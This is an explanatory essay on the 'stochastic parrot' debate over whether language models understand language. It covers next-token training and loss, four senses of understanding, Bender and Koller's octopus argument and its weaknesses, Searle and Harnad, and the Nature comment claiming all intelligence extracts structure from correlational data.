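# Do language models understand? The stochastic parrot objection and the claim that all intelligence extracts structure from correlational data

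## How a language model is trained, and four meanings of "understanding"

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by estimating which piece of text is likely to come next, adding a piece, and repeating the process. The models inside ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write software and hold long conversations, but researchers disagree about whether they understand the language they process. Sceptics often call them "stochastic parrots", a phrase popularized by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors in 2021 ("stochastic" means governed by chance). These sceptics object that a system trained to predict text learns how words combine but nothing about what they mean. In the best-known recent rebuttal, a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer that all intelligence, human or artificial,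 has to extract structure from correlational data, meaning records of what occurs together.

Specialists are split too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that roughly half of the natural language processing researchers surveyed in 2022 said training on text alone could give a model some real understanding of language. People disagree partly because they have different ideas of what training does to a model and because they use "understand" to mean several things.

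### Predicting the next token

Before training starts, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model takes in a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

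Real vocabularies are large, so this example allows only three possible next words after the text "The cat". The probabilities below come from Williamson's *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), a set of lecture notes for mathematicians. The words are made up for illustration.

| Possible next word | Model's probability | Loss if this word comes |
|---|---|---|
| purrs | 0.89 | 0.12 |
| barks | 0.10 | 2.30 |
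| sings | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. It is close to zero if that word is "purrs" and about forty times larger if it is "sings".

An untrained model gives each of the three words a probability of about one third, so its loss is about 1.10 whichever word comes next. Suppose that in real text "purrs" follows "The cat" in 89 cases out of 100, "barks" in ten and "sings" in one. A model that matched those frequencies would have an average loss of 0.38, and no model that sees only "The cat" could do better on average. The remaining 0.38 measures the unpredictability of the text itself, which information theorists call its entropy.

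For a whole text the losses add up, each token predicted from everything before it:

loss = −[log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

Training computes how a small change in each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would alter the loss, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Williamson describes a small model trained on Shakespeare. After 200 steps it continues "to be or not" with what looks like random letters, after 1,000 steps it produces mostly English words, and by step 2,400 it writes a passable imitation of Shakespeare. Engineers call this stage of training pretraining and the resulting model a base model.

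The formula uses only the probability the model gave to the word that came next, not whether the text is true or how the model arrived at that probability. People draw opposite conclusions from this. Williamson offers two passages with a word or symbol hidden. One is the opening of a 1909 algebra book about a monkey called Genius, where a reader can only make a reasonable guess. The other is a proof from a graduate textbook on algebraic geometry, where someone who knows the subject and has read the previous page can name the missing symbol with near certainty. He concludes that a system very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding". The proof shows that some predictions take more than familiarity with phrasing. But the loss is an average, and ordinary text has far more easy words than symbols like the one hidden in the proof, so a model can have a low loss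 and still do badly on the proof.

### Counting words and computing states

The oldest method of prediction is counting. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, opened a book at random, read until he found the word he had last written down, copied the word that followed it, and repeated the process with another book. The resulting text, which begins "the head and in frontal attack on an English writer", is nonsense as a whole, although each pair of neighbouring words is plausible.

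A program that works like this is called an n-gram model. It stores how often each sequence of n words occurs. To calculate the probability of a word, it divides the number of times that word followed the preceding n − 1 words by the number of times those preceding words occurred. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines the same ratio for a preceding string of any length.

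The method runs out of data almost at once. When Williamson wrote his notes, Google found no page containing the phrase "tickled an echidna". If a context never occurred in the data, the fraction is zero over zero and the table gives no prediction. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five, while one well-known collection drawn from the internet in 2006 has counts for just over a billion.

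Modern language models use a different design, the transformer. It converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of processing blocks. In each block, an operation called attention updates a token's vector with information from the tokens before it. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of "bat", whose vector may start with features of both sport and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier. After the last block, a final layer turns the vectors into probabilities for the next token. The vectors in between are internal states of the model, which researchers can read and alter.

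An n-gram table contains only word combinations and their counts, as anyone can check by opening it. A transformer has no such table. Its parameters define a computation that returns probabilities after "tickled an echidna" as readily as after "The cat". It is an open question whether that computation is a smoothed and compressed version of the counts, something closer to the facts about echidnas, or a messy mixture of the two.

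Keller and Eisenmann call it a misconception that a simple training objective implies unsophisticated processing. They point out that evolution has simple criteria, survival and reproduction, yet produced animals that defend territory and form social bonds. This is a fair reply to anyone who argues from the objective alone, but it doesn't show what any particular model has learned.

How a learner handles new cases depends partly on its inductive bias, meaning the patterns it favours before training. Given the numbers 2, 4, 8, a learner that favours doubling continues with 16, while one that favours quadratic formulas can fit n² − n + 2 and continue with 14. Both rules fit the three numbers, so the data don't determine which to use. The structure of the data also matters. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics* (2025) argues that neural networks succeed on real images largely because such images have a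 very specific structure that makes learning easier, and not only because of limits on what the networks can implement.

Correlational data are records of what occurs together, collected without the learner changing anything. An intervention changes something from outside to see what follows, as an experiment does. Someone can learn from watching a barometer that storms follow when the needle drops, then learn that the needle doesn't cause them by pushing it down by hand and getting no storm. In pretraining, a model learns only from correlational data and makes no interventions.

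### What happens after pretraining

A base model makes a poor assistant. Williamson likens it to a slightly lossy compression of the internet, with output about as likely to contain insults, lies or gibberish as the pages it learned from. Developers therefore train it further, in a stage called post-training, using human feedback, reinforcement learning or practice with tools. One part of this is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of instructions and good responses. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) credits fine-tuning with improving mathematical reasoning and tool use as well as instruction following. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Developers also train "reasoning" models to generate intermediate tokens before they answer.

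Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge, so it does more than make an unchanged model polite. A current chatbot still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities no longer describe how a typical web page would continue.

Most leading systems don't work with text alone. Many convert images and sound into tokens and process them alongside words. A product may also run some of the model's output as a command, such as a database query, and feed the result back in. Lin cites GeneGPT, which connected an older OpenAI model to public genetics databases without changing the predictor itself. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test where models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. So when someone reports that "the model" can or can't do something, it matters what else the developers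 had attached to it.

It is less clear how much post-training adds. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* cites evidence from 2025 that common methods mostly make a useful first answer more likely, and that many of the underlying abilities already exist in the base model. If that holds, saying that nobody uses base models any more isn't enough to dismiss the parrot objection. But leading laboratories appear to keep many details of their post-training secret, as Williamson notes, and outsiders can't easily check whether the finding applies to the newest systems.

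### Four things people mean by "understanding"

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) recommend specifying which system is meant, and what it is supposed to understand, before arguing about whether it does. In the question "Do language models understand language?", "language models" could mean transformers in general, one trained model, a model with tools, or a model and its user working as a unit, and "language" could mean English syntax or the meanings of words. "Understand" also needs defining, because people use it to mean at least four things.

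Some mean *grounding*, a connection between words and the things outside language that they are about. Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe an image classifier that assigns a picture to "class 949". The label is about strawberries because the training pictures showed strawberries and the people who labelled them were referring to strawberries. Grounding depends on a system's history, so a system with the wrong history lacks it however well it performs. Philosophers disagree about what history a language model would need. Some think a model inherits the connection from the people who wrote its training text. Others insist that it needs senses and a body, or communicative intent, which is what a speaker means to bring about or convey with an utterance.

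Others use "understanding" to mean having and using a *world model*, an internal representation of the state and rules of a domain that the system uses to produce its outputs. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, defends a version of this view in which a system understands something when its internal model tracks real regularities, has a stable link to its target and supports reliable prediction. Chen, Grimm and colleagues illustrate why using the model matters by imagining a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. Most of us would hesitate to say that this person understands the law. People who share this meaning still reach different conclusions. *Beyond World Models* (2025) quotes two prominent AI researchers, Yann LeCun, who suggested in 2022 that world models may explain why humans and animals learn so much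 better than machines, and Andrew Ng, who wrote in 2023 that language models already build world models good enough to understand the world "to some extent".

The third meaning is *correct inference in new cases*, which is usually what a teacher wants an exam to test. It concerns what the system can do, regardless of what happens inside it. A high score on familiar questions is weak evidence of this ability, because a system can get one by memorizing answers, so the test has to include cases that differ from the training material.

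The last meaning is *taking part in communication* as a speaker who has intentions and can be held to what they say. Schlangen (2023), in *On General Language Understanding*, distinguishes a response that is a symptom of some inner state from one that offers a commitment. When a computer refuses someone a loan, the applicant wants to know why, and who answers for the decision if the reasons are bad. Schlangen doubts that such commitment can exist without human involvement. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further and holds that enriching a world model "never approaches meaning", because a representation is not a practice. That is a claim about what meaning is, so a discovery inside a network could hardly refute it. A tribunal has already had to decide who answers for what a chatbot says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Lin discusses, it held the airline liable for false information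 its chatbot gave a customer, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot might bear separate responsibility.

Chen, Grimm and colleagues describe two imaginary programs that show how these meanings differ. Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observations, while EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. On a particular test, LOOK-UP gets 83% correct and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance and the observations don't. But the table lists only whole seconds, so LOOK-UP can't give a distance for 2.5 seconds, while EQUATION gives about 31 metres.

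If LOOK-UP's entries are measurements of real falling objects, it has a good claim to grounding, but it has no representation of how distance depends on time and can't handle a new case. EQUATION has that representation and can handle a new case, but we know nothing about its history. Neither program can be held accountable for its answers. We can't say which one "really" understands falling objects until we choose a meaning of "understands".

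We rarely have to choose between these meanings of "understanding" when we talk about people, because a person who can explain a disease can usually also diagnose it and answer questions about it. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that inferring one ability from another is risky with language models, whose outputs come from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. A good explanation from a model is weaker evidence of a good diagnosis than it would be from a doctor.

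Queloz and Beckmann argue that we would still need the concept of understanding even if we dropped the word and talked about pattern-matching instead. Their example is a doctor who has to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. A score of 95% on a medical benchmark doesn't settle it, because the model could have earned the score through shortcuts and her case is unlike the ones in the test. She needs to know whether the model's patterns follow the causes of the disease or only the way people write about it. One could accept this distinction without using the word "understanding", but the distinction is hard to avoid, and both sides of the parrot dispute need it.

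The parrot objection is mainly about grounding and taking part in communication, while the claim that all intelligence extracts structure from data is most directly about world models and inference. Each side could therefore be right about the meanings of "understanding" it addresses without refuting the other.

Philosophers disagree about whether understanding requires consciousness, as Chen, Grimm and colleagues note, and some hold that a certain kind of understanding, such as understanding grief, depends on having felt something. The dispute here doesn't depend on settling that question, because one can ask whether a model's words connect to the world, or whether it gets new cases right, without first deciding whether the model is conscious.

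## The stochastic parrot objection and the argument behind it

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which is mostly about whether language models can become too big. Models were growing quickly. BERT, from 2019, had 340 million parameters and learned from 16 gigabytes of text, while Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters and learned from 745 gigabytes. The paper warns about the energy and money this took, datasets too large for anyone to document, and models that pick up racist and sexist language from the internet and repeat it. It recommends weighing the environmental harm and financial cost first, choosing and documenting data carefully, and looking for research that doesn't need ever larger models.

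Google reportedly fired two of the paper's authors, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, over it. In 2023 the American Dialect Society made "stochastic parrot" its AI-related word of the year, according to *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an interview with Bender about the metaphor. Most of the paper's warnings would hold even if language models understood every word they processed, but the part people remember is its definition of a stochastic parrot.

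"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, based on the probabilities with which those forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". Linguistic form is the observable part of language, such as letters on a page or sounds in the air, apart from its meaning. In the interview, Bender says she now prefers the verb "to parrot", meaning to repeat without understanding, to the noun, because real parrots undoubtedly have inner lives. Because the output is stochastic, it usually isn't a word-for-word copy, so the fact that chatbots write new sentences doesn't refute the objection.

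Just before the definition, the authors argue that a language model produces text without an intention to communicate, a model of the world, or a model of what the reader is thinking. They say it must lack all three because its training never involved telling a listener anything. Salvaggio (2026), an artist who respects the paper, reads the passage line by line in *🎯🦜* and considers the reply that much of the internet consists of people telling other people things. He answers that the text preserves the form of those exchanges but leaves out the intent. He finds the claim about the reader harder to defend, since developers use human feedback to fit a model's text to an imagined reader.

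These three claims are separate. A language model could have a detailed model of the world without any wish to communicate, and researchers can look for a world model inside a network.

### Meaning as a pairing of words and intentions

The parrot paper doesn't argue at length that language models work without meaning. It takes the point from *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which Bender wrote with another computational linguist, Alexander Koller ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding). They don't number their steps, but the argument runs like this:

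1. Form is any observable realization of language, such as marks, bytes or movements of the mouth. *(Definition)*
2. Meaning is a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to evoke. *(Definition)*
3. To understand an expression e is to recover the intent i behind it. *(Definition)*
4. Communicative intents are about something outside language. *(A claim about how people use language)*
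5. The training data of a language model contain only form. *(Empirical)*
6. Form alone doesn't carry enough information for a learner to work out M. *(Presented as true in principle, but it depends on facts about text and the world)*
7. So a model that learns from form alone doesn't learn meaning and doesn't understand. *(Conclusion)*

Bender and Koller also predict that such a model's use of language will sooner or later diverge from that of someone who understands it. This claim is also empirical, and it is the one anyone can test by talking to a model.

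Bender and Koller place a "standing meaning" between the expression and the intent, which is what the words conventionally mean whoever uses them. A listener works out the standing meaning first, then uses the situation and some guesses about the speaker to infer the intent. In her February lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, Bender (2026) gives an example of the gap between standing meaning and intent. Someone wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. A second person says yes. The first person concludes that the second thinks they should take the umbrella, but the second objects that they said no such thing. Both know what "yes" means, but they disagree about what the speaker committed to by saying it.

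Most people who say a chatbot understands a sentence probably have something closer to standing meaning in mind. Bender and Koller deny that a model can learn this from form either, so their conclusion doesn't depend only on how they define meaning. But a reader who rejects definition 3 can accept that a model never recovers anyone's intent and still think it knows what "umbrella" means.

Premise 5 was accurate for the models of 2020, but not for chatbots that also learn from images and human ratings. Bender and Koller allow that a learner might pick up meaning if its data pair the text with something outside it. Their conclusion covers models trained on form alone, so people who apply it to current products need a further argument.

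That leaves premise 6. A simple case shows why it is plausible. Imagine two groups of islanders who talk in exactly the same way, except that one group uses "coconut" for coconuts and "mango" for mangoes, while the other group swaps the words, and the two fruits have also swapped roles in their lives. Both groups produce the same texts. In general, if two ways of pairing words with things, M₁ and M₂, make every text equally probable, then

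P(text | M₁) = P(text | M₂)

and no amount of text will tell a learner which pairing is right.

But the swap has to be complete. Suppose someone writes that coconuts have a hard shell and float. The second group must live in a world where mangoes have hard shells and float, or mean something different by "shell" and "float". The more people write about, the more of the world has to be swapped to keep the texts identical. It isn't obvious whether any rival pairing would stay consistent with billions of sentences, and theorists have since studied the question with formal proofs. Bender and Koller support premise 6 mainly with thought experiments, and their definitions don't settle the question.

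### The octopus

In the best known of these, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns, and over time it learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

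This might work for small talk, because a reply about a nice evening only has to fit the conversation so far. Next, A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. The octopus has never come across a coconut or a rope, but it has noticed that B tends to say something encouraging after messages worded like this one, so it tells A that the catapult is a cool idea. A may be satisfied, but Bender and Koller say that only A gives the reply its meaning.

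Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who has a couple of sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would be exposed at this point because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. They typed a similar plea into GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which continued with "You're not going to get away with this!"

The catapult is the more convincing part of the story, because people do supply meaning that isn't there. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966 from a handful of rules. If a user typed "You hate me", one rule swapped the pronouns, added a stock phrase and returned "What makes you think I hate you?" The program imitated a psychotherapist, so it didn't need to know anything about the world. Bender explains in El País's *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) that readers reflexively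 consider what an author must have wanted to convey with these words in this order, even when there is no author. She says in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026) that companies encourage the habit by letting a chatbot write "I" and by showing the dots that mean someone is typing. So a user's feeling of being understood is poor evidence that a chatbot understands.

The bear is a weaker example because it treats two abilities as one. The first is recognizing a bear or a stick when faced with one, which the octopus can't do. The second is writing something that helps A. B can't see A's sticks either, and can send only words down the cable. A respondent that had read enough about bears, sticks and sharp points might write helpful words without being able to recognize a stick. The octopus has heard only two people chatting about their evenings, whereas a language model has been trained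 on what a great many people wrote about bears. Bender and Koller anticipated the reply that there is a huge amount of text, and answered that more form is still only form. This is a fair answer about recognizing sticks, but it doesn't show that the advice would be useless. GPT-2 gave useless advice, while current chatbots answer this kind of plea sensibly.

### Java and "three plus five equals"

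Bender and Koller give two more thought experiments. In the first, a model learns from all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but it never sees a program run or gets one paired with its inputs and outputs. A tester then gives it a program and asks for the result. In the second, a model learns from English text and, separately, from many photographs, with nothing to connect the two. The tester shows it a photograph and asks how many dogs in it are jumping. Bender and Koller think it is clear that both models must fail, because nothing in their training connects the code to what it does or the words to the pictures.

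Java makes a good test case because a program's meaning is much better defined than that of an everyday remark. Real code complicates the case because it includes unit tests, which state what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller acknowledged this but argued that a learner could use unit tests only if its developer had equipped it to recognize and interpret them, which would give it some grounding in addition to form.

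It is hard to see why a developer would have to do that. In the training data a unit test is a string of characters like any other, and a model that predicts the expected value correctly lowers its loss. Ordinary text also contains many statements that work like unit tests, such as descriptions of what happens to beaten egg whites in recipes and the printed answers in arithmetic books. If such statements count as grounding, large collections of text already contain some, and premise 5 is false. If they count only as form, form carries more information than the Java example suggests. Researchers have since trained networks on program text to find out what the networks learn.

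Bender and Koller make their boldest claim in an appendix. They gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals", looked at five continuations, and concluded that the problem was beyond GPT-2. They argued that it was also beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model that learns only by predicting text.

This was already wrong when Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. That May, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* had described OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 got essentially every two-digit addition right and about 80% of three-digit ones. The GPT-3 team searched the training data for the three-digit problems and found fewer than 1% of them, so the model can't have been looking up most of the answers.

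The claim was weak even in principle. "Three plus five equals eight" is a common enough phrase that an n-gram table, which only counts word sequences, could complete it. A defender of Bender and Koller can correctly say that completing the sentence isn't the same as understanding it. But then the sentence never tested understanding, and GPT-2's failure wasn't evidence for their argument.

The same result is a problem for Bender's claim in the 2025 interview that a model only ever works out a likely next word and that when its output is true, "that's by chance". Blind guessing among the 199 possible sums of two numbers below 100 would be right about once in 200 tries, while GPT-3 was right nearly every time. Bender is correct if "by chance" means that the training objective doesn't include truth. But people who write down sums mostly get them right, so a model that predicts their writing well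 will mostly get them right too, just as it would learn to predict nonsense in subjects where people mostly write nonsense.

### The Chinese room and the dictionary

The octopus thought experiment has a precursor in John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He knows no Chinese, but he uses the rulebook to match the symbols by their shapes and passes other symbols out. If the rules are good enough, his answers look like those of a native speaker. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he doesn't understand a word of Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

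The best-known objection to Searle's argument, called the systems reply, is that the man is only one component, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics replied that a man who runs a program in his head might contain a second system that understands Chinese, even though he doesn't.

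Neither side has a decisive argument. The systems reply shows that the man's ignorance doesn't prove the system's ignorance, but it gives no positive reason to think that the system understands. It is still a useful warning for language models. Nobody thinks that a single multiplication inside a transformer understands English, but we can't infer from this whether the transformer as a whole does.

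Searle grants that the answers coming out of the room are perfect, so no conversation could prove him wrong. Bender and Koller ask what a learner can get from text, and they predict that their octopus will be caught, which makes their argument more interesting to a scientist and easier to refute. If a model does well on the bear, the catapult and the sums, someone who says that it still doesn't *really* understand is making Searle's argument rather than Bender and Koller's.

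The other precursor is Stevan Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Harnad, a cognitive scientist, asked how the symbols in a system could have meaning for the system itself, rather than only for the people who interpret them. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads to more symbols to look up. This would be very hard but possible for someone who already speaks another language. Harnad compared it to codebreaking, which relies on knowledge of the world and of other languages. Someone with no first language, he thought, would go from definition to definition endlessly without learning what any symbol meant.

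His solution was to connect some of the symbols to the senses. The system would store likenesses of what it perceives and learn which features distinguish a category such as horses. Names for those categories could then combine into descriptions of things the system had never seen. If it has grounded "horse" and "stripes", it can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and recognize a zebra the first time it sees one.

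Harnad's zebra example weakens the more sweeping versions of the parrot objection. On his account, a learner that has grounded a basic vocabulary can get many more meanings from text alone, so the problem he posed applies fully only to a system with no grounded words. A model trained on captioned photographs, unlike the one in Bender and Koller's dog example, may already have some grounded words.

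### Eight claims under one phrase

People now call language models stochastic parrots for largely unrelated reasons, and only some of their claims can be tested against evidence.

| What someone may mean by it | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The model is a table of word counts | Good predictions for word sequences that never occurred in its data |
| It does well only on problems like those in its training text | Correct answers to problems that are really new |
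| It has no model of the world | A representation inside the network that tracks a domain and affects the output |
| It can't learn anything once training ends | Use of new information from the prompt or from an outside memory |
| Its words have no connection to things | Depends on which theory of grounding is correct |
| It has no goals of its own | Depends on what counts as its own |
| Nobody can hold it to what it says | A change in law or custom |
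| It has no inner life | No agreed test exists |

The first claim is false, because a transformer has no table of counts. People often make this point by saying that a transformer isn't a Markov chain, a process whose next step depends only on its present state. Strictly speaking, a transformer that reads at most the last 1,000 tokens is one, because the whole 1,000-token window can be treated as the state. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ such states, so no one could fill in a table of them from data. Calling the transformer a Markov chain is therefore correct but doesn't explain how it arrives at its probabilities.

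Attributing the first claim to the paper is also unfair. Bender and colleagues describe n-gram models, word vectors and transformers as successive steps in the field's history, and note that transformers kept improving with size where an earlier kind of network hadn't. They define a language model by its training task, predicting strings, rather than by its internal workings. But "haphazardly stitching together" does sound like a description of word counting, so it is understandable that readers took it for one.

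The next two claims are the ones worth testing. The fourth is weak as it stands, because GPT-3 could already pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. If only a change to the model's parameters counts as learning, the claim is about storage and has little bearing on understanding.

Bender and Koller's most central claim is about grounding. It is easy to overlook if one sorts these arguments only by their claims about reasoning, since a system can reason well and still lack grounding. Experiments can show what contact with the world a system has had, but not whether it is the right kind of contact.

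The claim about accountability concerns social standing. Salvaggio says he uses "stochastic parrot" in roughly this sense, to mean systems that write fluently with no informed intention and no accountability. One can agree with him without taking a view on how well the model reasons. In the Air Canada case, for example, a tribunal refused to treat a chatbot as a responsible party, and it did so without measuring the chatbot's intelligence.

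When interviewers raised the subject of people who take offence on behalf of AI, Bender said that such people take "stochastic parrot" to mean the model has no inner life, "which is true", and that this is what she and her co-authors mean by it. She may well be right that language models have no inner life, but the arguments about octopuses and string prediction don't establish it. Someone who defends this reading of the phrase needs a theory of consciousness.

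Because "stochastic parrot" has so many meanings, it is easy to defend the phrase by switching between them. Someone might say that models are parrots because they can't add, then say the claim was about accountability once a model adds correctly. Critics of the phrase also confuse its meanings when they treat a high exam score as a refutation of the point about grounding.

### What the authors say in 2026

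Both Bender and Mitchell have tried to narrow the phrase. Bender told *IEEE Spectrum* in June 2026 that it refers specifically to large language models that generate synthetic text and was never a label for all AI, according to a summary of the interview in AInauten News' *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"* (2026). The phrase would not apply, for example, to a program that predicts protein shapes.

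In the 2025 interview, Bender recalls that she and her co-authors felt "on thin ice" with this part of the paper, because in late 2020 most language models were components of other systems and didn't write anything themselves. In automatic transcription, for example, one program produced several possible word sequences from the sound, and the language model ranked them by how much they looked like ordinary text. The information came from the person speaking. But OpenAI had already begun to use its models to generate text, and Bender and her co-authors worried that readers would mistake the output for the words of someone who vouched for them.

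In a March post, *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*, Mitchell (2026) makes a slightly different distinction. She separates language models from the AI systems that developers build around them, and says that the phrase doesn't apply to the systems. She also says that people associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that a language model is intelligent when it produces fluent language. She calls this "an error in logic that the framing was designed to name".

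She is right that the inference is bad, as ELIZA showed. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and people who credit current models with some understanding often cite evidence other than fluency, such as correct answers to new problems. The 2021 definition is also more than a warning about bad inferences, because it includes the explicit claim that language models work without reference to meaning.

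Mitchell's distinction raises the question of how much difference the rest of the system makes. Salvaggio considers a chatbot that can look up live data on whether a train has left the station. He thinks this makes the chatbot more useful but changes little about meaning, because the model receives the train's status as more text. The lookup seems to matter more than that. If the train is late, the data change and so does the answer, so there is a causal path from the train to the words. The octopus had no such path from coconuts to its replies, which was the point of the story. A defender of the objection can still say that a causal path isn't enough for meaning, but that requires an argument beyond the one Bender and Koller gave.

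Bender's position has broadened in other ways. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) object to almost any human term for these systems, including "reasoning", "hallucinating" and even "mistakes". They write that "even the most flawless execution of a task" that we associate with intelligence wouldn't make a system intelligent. They cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 about researchers who name part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then assume that it understands. McDermott told them to call it "G0034" instead and see whether they could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

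This is good advice, and it leaves researchers a way to answer the objection. If flawless performance isn't enough, the evidence has to come from how the system works. Bender asks for something similar in her encyclopedia article, where she writes that claims about a language model's "capabilities" remain unsupported without a theory of how it gets results better than chance. Her alternative explanation is that the model reproduces the distribution of word forms and its testers read the output as reasoning. Researchers can check this explanation, at least in part, by examining the network.

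In her February lecture, she gives a different account of meaning. She describes communication as a joint activity in which people use language to convey and work out each other's intentions, even when one of them is long dead and the other is reading their book. On this view, the meaning isn't in the text, so neither a better text predictor nor a discovery inside a network would bring a machine any closer to it. This is an attractive account of conversation, but as an objection to language models it is much harder to test than the octopus thought experiment.

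In the same lecture, Bender showed an extract from the *Nature* comment by Chen, Belkin and colleagues as a recent example of an argument she rejects, which compares language models to blind and Deafblind people. She finds the comparison dehumanizing because it likens people, on the basis of their disability, to something plainly not human. Her objection doesn't dispute the observation behind the comparison, that people can develop concepts without a particular sense.

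## The claim that all intelligence extracts structure from correlational data

In their *Nature* comment, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that current language models already have general intelligence. Their remark about correlational data is one sentence in their reply to an objection, and the rest of the comment explains its purpose.

The comment informally defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and drops requirements that no individual person meets, such as never making mistakes or mastering every field. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, the next is gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary discovery, which very few humans achieve. The comment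 places current models past the first two tiers. It relies on behaviour because we don't "peer inside their heads" when we judge other people, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* (2026).

The comment then responds to a list of objections. It takes the parrot objection to mean that models only recombine patterns from their training data and must therefore fail on truly new problems. It replies that current models do solve new problems, including unpublished ones in mathematics, and that nothing guarantees that human intelligence isn't itself a sophisticated stochastic parrot. It then argues that "all intelligence, human or artificial, must extract structure from correlational data", and that the question is how deep the extraction goes.

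Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written something similar four days after ChatGPT came out in 2022: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u" (quoted in Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*). Altman's version equates people and models, while the one in *Nature* gives a reason for comparing them and allows that one may go much deeper than the other.

This reply addresses only part of the parrot objection. Bender and Koller argued that text alone can't connect words to things. Even a model that solved every new problem in mathematics wouldn't necessarily refute that argument.

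### The training objective and what it produces

Two arguments support the idea that a text predictor could extract deep structure. The first is that a training objective doesn't determine the mechanism that training produces. Scott Alexander made this case in a 2026 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. When a commenter took the essay to say that language models are about as intelligent as people, another reader replied that Alexander claims only that "it's just a next-token predictor" has no bearing on whether a system is intelligent, is conscious or has a world model.

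Gomes and Shyam (2024) take a similar position in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*. They describe next-token prediction as a method for acquiring language, one that implies nothing about how the learner will use it. They also say that their argument does not establish that current systems have any particular ability.

Keller and Eisenmann's comparison with evolution supports the same point but favours neither side. If natural selection can produce both an oak and a mathematician, then we can infer very little about whether a model understands anything from the fact that it learned by predicting text.

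An objective still limits what training is likely to produce. Natural selection acted on animals that had to find food and avoid falls, whereas pretraining scores only the probabilities a model gives to tokens. Pretraining doesn't directly favor an ability that never improves those probabilities, although the ability could arise as a by-product.

### Prediction as compression

The second argument is that finding the process behind the data helps to predict it well. It goes back to Claude Shannon, who in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) had people guess a text one letter at a time. In one trial, the reader guessed 89 of 129 letters and spaces correctly at the first attempt. Shannon imagined giving this reader an identical twin who would make the same guesses. The twin could then reconstruct the text from just the number of guesses each letter took. Most of these numbers would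 be ones, so the message would be shorter than the text, and a better guesser would make it shorter still.

When the predictor gives probabilities instead of guesses, an ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a token with predicted probability p. A token with probability 1/8 takes three bits, the answers to three yes-or-no questions. The total for a whole text is the training loss from the first section in different units, so lowering the loss is the same task as shortening the code. Dividing a loss in natural logarithms by 0.693 converts it to bits. The model gave "purrs" a probability of 0.89, so it takes 0.17 bits, while "sings", at 0.01, takes 6.64.

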